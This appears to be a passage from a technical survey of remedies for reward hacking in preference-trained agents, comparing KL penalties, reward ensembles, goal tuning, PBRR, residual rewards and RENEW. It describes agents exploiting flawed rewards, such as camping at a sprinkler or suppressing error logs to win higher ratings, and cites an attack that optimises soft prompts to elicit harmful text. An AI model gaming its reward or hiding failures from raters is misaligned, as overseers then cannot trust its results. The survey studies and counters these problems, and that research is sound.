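A penalty on distance from the reference policy also discourages good new behaviour that the reward model can score accurately. Dai, Chen and colleagues found that their reward model was much less accurate on replies unlike its training data. Their behaviour-supported method therefore lowers the estimated value of only those steps that the training data doesn't support. It can't correct errors within the training data. A robot's movements never repeat exactly, so someone must also decide how close a movement must be to the data to count as supported.

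As an agent trains on a fixed set of pairs with a direct objective such as DPO, its runs increasingly differ from those in the pairs. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each pair according to how much more likely the current policy is than the reference policy to produce the runs in that pair. This makes training on the fixed pairs more like training on fresh ones.

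In long runs, these weights become extreme. If each action in a 200-step run has become 5% more likely, the whole run has become $1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000$ times more likely. Nguyen's team caps the weights so that a few pairs don't dominate training. But if most pairs reach the cap, they count about equally again and the correction is largely lost. Reweighting also can't help with behaviour that appears in none of the pairs.

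Ensembles of reward models are an older way to find scores that the data doesn't support. A developer fits several models to the same labels from different random starting weights, then uses the lowest score or subtracts a penalty for disagreement. In the earlier example, a spinning robot arm at a distance of 5 and a speed of 60 scored 1 under −distance + 0.1 × speed. A second model that had learned −distance − 0.05 × speed would score the same arm at −8, so using the lower score would remove the incentive to spin.

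If the second model had learned −distance + 0.08 × speed, the lower score would be −0.2, still higher than the score of an arm resting at a distance of 1. This is a realistic worry because every model would have learned from the same labelled runs, in which speed was weakly correlated with success.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that cautious scoring of this kind reduced the decline in language models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also found a benefit, but some exploitation remained because all the reward models in an ensemble could make the same mistake.

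### Is a frozen policy safer?

Preference Goal Tuning's better results in changed scenes suggest that it is less prone to memorising a place. If a tuned goal exploits the signal, a developer can discard it. A frozen policy also can't learn a new skill to exploit the signal, such as moving an arm in a way it couldn't before.

The policy may already be capable of behaviour that exploits a faulty preference signal, and training the 512 numbers in the goal vector may well find a goal that makes this behaviour common. A capable policy is more useful to tune because it can do many things, but it probably also has more behaviours that could exploit the signal. The tuned vector may also end up far from any goal the encoder produces from a real video, with unpredictable results.

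Language models give some evidence on both sides, because developers can tune them with soft prompts, trained vectors that go in front of a frozen model's input:

- Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found that soft prompts carried over to new kinds of text better than full fine-tuning. This agrees with the Minecraft results.
- Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Waywardness*, found soft prompts that solved one task well although the nearest ordinary words described a different or even contradictory task. Looking up the video closest to a tuned latent goal may therefore be a poor way to learn what the goal makes the agent do.
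- Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, optimised input vectors to make safety-trained language models produce harmful text. This worked more efficiently than fine-tuning the models.

The last result shows that a frozen model can still be made to produce unwanted behaviour. But it comes from a deliberate attack, whereas a faulty preference signal usually rewards bad behaviour only in some cases. The evidence suggests that tuning a goal reduces overfitting and protects performance on other tasks, but it doesn't establish that tuning a goal reduces exploitation of a faulty signal.

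A direct test would use a signal with a known flaw, such as the largest number of logs held at any moment. The developer would tune the goal in one copy of the agent and the whole policy in another until both earned the same score, then compare how much wood each brought home. Zhao's experiments with Preference Goal Tuning don't include such a test. Until then, a cautious developer could restrict the search to weighted averages of goals from real videos, which keeps the goal vector near familiar ones but may exclude the best goal.

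### Repairing a reward with fresh comparisons

None of these restrictions corrects the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that someone wrote by hand and use comparisons to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction $g$ to the original reward:

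$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s').$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Run this policy and a reference policy $k$ times each.
3. Pair every run of one policy with every run of the other, and label which run in each of the $k^2$ pairs is better.
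4. Fit the correction again to all the labels collected so far.

The reference policy can be an old controller or a rough imitation of a few demonstrations. It provides a contrast with the trained policy, because if every run of the trained policy exploits the same flaw, comparing those runs with each other gives little evidence about the flaw.

### A loss that lowers scores first

A label can show that the reward ranks two runs wrongly without showing which score to change. In the earlier log-counting example, the run that ends in lava scores 10 and the safe run 8, but people prefer the safe run. Lowering the lava run to 7 or raising the safe run to 11 would fit the label equally well, because the safe run would score 1 higher either way.

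Hatgis-Kessell's team favours lowering the score of the bad run. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\, \underset{D^+}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\, \underset{D^-}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau^+)^2\right],$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the sum of the corrections over a run, with later steps discounted. The three terms do different jobs:

- The first is the usual cross-entropy loss, which makes the corrected reward agree with the labels.
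- The second covers $D^+$, the pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and discourages changes to either run.
- The third covers $D^-$, the pairs it ranked wrongly, and discourages changes to the preferred run $\tau^+$.

In the example, lowering the lava run's score by 3 adds nothing to the third term, but raising the safe run's score by 3 adds $9\lambda_2$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough labels can eventually outweigh the preference for lowering scores over raising them.

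The loss is suited to rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. It also prevents the agent from copying the reference policy. In one test, an agent had to water tomatoes, and the reference policy watered only three. The usual loss alone raised the reward for the reference policy's actions, so the agent repeated them and never explored the rest of the garden.

### What the repaired rewards achieved

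The team tested PBRR on four tasks where agents trained on the hand-written reward exploit it. The last column gives the number of comparisons in each round.

| Task | What the hand-written reward got wrong | What the agent did | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewarded average speed instead of short commutes | Blocked a slip road so that cars already on the motorway could drive fast | 361 |
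| Tomatoes | Also rewarded visits to a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered | Stayed at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Insulin | Put the cost of treatment ahead of health | Saved money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when few people were infected | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR clearly outperformed every other method on three tasks. On the traffic task, it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. Within the number of labels tested, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks, and its policies always did better than the reference policy.

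The team later repeated the main comparison with nine runs of each method. PBRR was significantly better than every baseline on three tasks in at least one round. No baseline was significantly better than PBRR after labelling began. Requiring only one significant round is a lenient standard, but PBRR's central estimates were also better from the second round onwards.

Learning a reward from scratch often gave unstable results. After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato task, the learned reward counted every visit to a tomato, while the true reward counted only the first. The agent therefore stayed beside one plant. Keeping the original reward and penalising distance from the reference policy also did worse than PBRR, even though the team used the true reward to choose the best penalty.

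Human labellers could answer all these comparisons by ranking a much smaller number of runs. Pairing 19 runs of each policy gives 361 comparisons, which a person could answer by ranking those 38 runs from best to worst. On the pandemic task, the 6,241 comparisons come from 158 runs. If the agent is large, training a new policy in every round may cost more than the labels.

All the evidence came from computer-generated labels. They were produced from the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model, so they included random errors but none caused by misunderstanding a run. Performance on the tomato task fell when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the labels noisier, so that a pair that would have been labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

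### Where reward repair stops working

PBRR can settle on a policy that beats the reference policy but is far from the best. Suppose an agent can choose one of four actions:

| Action | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C, the reference policy's choice | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 9 |

The agent first chooses A. People prefer C to A, so the correction lowers A's reward below 3. The agent now chooses B, which people prefer to C. The reward already ranks B above C, so it doesn't change again, and the agent never tries D.

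The team proves that once PBRR's trained policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free, regret-based labels for every pair of runs the two policies can produce. A version with extra exploration has a guarantee like that of *Dueling RL*, but the team didn't use this version in the experiments because its calculations are impractical for large tasks.

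The reference policy didn't have to be good. Even a randomly initialised one worked about as well, apparently because its runs only needed to differ from the trained policy's in useful ways. But the original reward had to contain some information, since PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task when it started from a random reward.

Overoptimisation can also return after the repair. On the insulin task, a new policy trained on the repaired reward eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, but longer training did no harm on the traffic and pandemic tasks. It is therefore safest to train for about as long as during the repair, or to collect new comparisons before training longer.

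PBRR's pairing rule may also be useful for Preference Goal Tuning, which normally compares the current agent's runs with each other. When Hatgis-Kessell's team replaced half of PBRR's pairs with pairs of the current agent's runs, early results got worse on two tasks, although the change eventually helped on the pandemic task. A developer could add pairs that compare a run using the tuned goal with a run using the original goal from the same start. No one has shown that PBRR's pairing rule helps a method without a reward function.

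### Residual reward models

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but mainly to reduce the number of labels needed. This prior reward can be a simple hand-written rule, a function written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction learns from labelled pairs taken from the agent's own past behaviour, using the ordinary preference loss and no separate reference policy.

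On a simulated button-pressing task, training a reward network on demonstrations and then training it further led to only 20% success. Keeping the network fixed after the demonstrations and learning a correction led to 100%. Cao and colleagues think the network became unstable in the first case because the training loss changed.

The prior also helped with wrong labels. The table shows success at pressing the button when a program deliberately reversed some of the labels.

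| Reward | 10% wrong labels (% success) | 15% wrong labels (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences only | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| Hand-written prior plus correction | 98.8 | 46.0 |
| Language-model prior plus correction | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Prior from demonstrations plus correction | 46.5 | 28.8 |

A sensible prior gives the agent a reason to approach the button even when the labels are unreliable. But the agent can't use the prior to tell which labels are wrong, and performance fell sharply as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 15%.

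Five volunteers made 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, and the agent learned faster with a prior than without one. The volunteers saw each segment's total reward on the screen, so their answers weren't fully independent of the reward. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with a simple distance prior picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95% of trials, while policies trained without a prior never succeeded. A program supplied the labels for the robot-arm tasks.

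These results show that a correction can speed up learning, but not that it stops exploitation. When Hatgis-Kessell's team tried the method on the tomato task, the agent went straight to the sprinkler. Its runs differed mainly in how many tomatoes it passed on the way, so the labels raised the reward for passing those tomatoes. The agent kept taking the same route and never reached most of the garden. The team suspects that the method did well on robots because the priors there already led to real progress.

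Cao's team scales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. If the prior overvalues an exploit by 3 at every step, the correction can't remove the whole error.

### Repairing a simulator

An agent can exploit errors in a simulator even when the reward is correct. Developers can train a network, called a world model, to predict what follows each action, then let an agent practise inside it. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, the agent will learn to plan routes through the wall, and those plans will fail in the real world.

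Ordinary preference labels can make exploitation worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined runs through a maze, one that takes seven steps around a wall and one that takes three by going through it. Someone asked which run is better at the task may choose the faster one, but will reject it if asked which is more physically realistic.

RENEW uses the answers about realism to train the world model. The score of a run is its log-likelihood under the model:

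$$\ell(\tau) = \sum_t \log \hat{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probability that the world model gives to the next state. The Bradley–Terry loss then makes realistic transitions more likely and unrealistic ones less likely. The policy's action probabilities don't enter the score, so the labels change the simulator and not the agent's aims.

Training a world model from scratch on preference comparisons took about a million of them to reach an error comparable to training on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing world model is more practical. RENEW trains several copies of the model and collects most of its comparisons in situations where the copies disagree, because the model is probably least reliable there.

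Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes, using 1,600 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of transitions the world model predicted correctly, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Maze | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Asking for comparisons where the copies disagreed also helped preserve what the model already knew. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread comparisons increased the prediction error by 14%, while RENEW reduced it by 32%. But in two simple tasks with continuous movement, evenly spread comparisons worked better in the standard setting, possibly because disagreement was a less reliable sign of error there.

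The experiments measured the world model's errors but didn't train an agent in the repaired model, so it is unclear how much exploitation the repair prevents. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of square and move, so an accuracy of 97.2% could leave up to 11 wrong predictions. An agent can exploit the model if just one of these lets it pass through a wall, and training will tend to find that error.

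The labels for RENEW came from a program with access to the true transitions, and each comparison covered a single step. People can easily see a robot pass through a wall, but they may miss an object that slides slightly too far. Copies of a world model can also all make the same wrong prediction, and RENEW would then not prioritize that prediction for labeling.

### Errors that all labellers share

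Restrictions and corrections both fail when every labeller makes the same mistake. In the earlier example of hidden installation failures, raters correctly valued logging errors at 3.5 but valued suppressing errors at 4.5, although its true return was 3.0.

Suppose the reference policy chooses each option half the time. A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ makes the best policy suppress errors in a share of runs equal to

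$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4.5 - 3.5)/\beta}}.$$

The share is 73% for $\beta = 1$ and 52% for $\beta = 10$. A stronger penalty brings it closer to the original 50% but never below, so at best the penalty preserves the agent's original behaviour.

An ensemble does no better, because with enough labels every reward model in it scores suppressing errors 1 higher than logging them. Neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement then changes the order. The chi-squared guarantee doesn't apply either, because the perceived and true returns are negatively correlated.

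New labels from the same raters would repeat the mistake. In the tomato task, PBRR worked because the labels reflected which tomatoes were actually watered. Raters who saw only whether the tomatoes looked watered would have preferred the sprinkler, and the repair would have left the exploit in place. The labels improve only if the raters learn what was hidden, for instance by seeing the full error log or testing the soil.

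The table matches each remedy to the errors it can reduce and those it leaves.

| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on actions | High scores for behaviour unlike the reference policy's | Errors that the agent can reach through many small changes, and extreme scoring errors |
| Chi-squared penalty on states visited | High scores in states the reference policy rarely visits | Errors that are common in the reference policy's own runs |
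| Behaviour-supported regularisation | Errors outside the reward model's training data | Errors within that data |
| Importance sampling for direct objectives | Mismatch between fixed pairs and the agent's current runs | Behaviour that appears in no pair |
| Ensemble of reward models | Errors on which the models disagree | Errors that all the models share |
| Tuned goal with a frozen policy | Exploits that need a new skill, and damage to other tasks | Exploits the policy can already carry out |
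| Preference-Based Reward Repair | Exploits in the current agent's runs that labellers can see | Good behaviour that neither policy tries, and mistakes all labellers share |
| Residual reward model | Slow learning and some wrong labels, given a useful prior | Exploits common to all the agent's runs |
| RENEW | Visible physical mistakes in a learned simulator | Subtle physical errors and a wrong reward |
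| More information for labellers | Mistakes about hidden outcomes | Whatever the extra information doesn't show |
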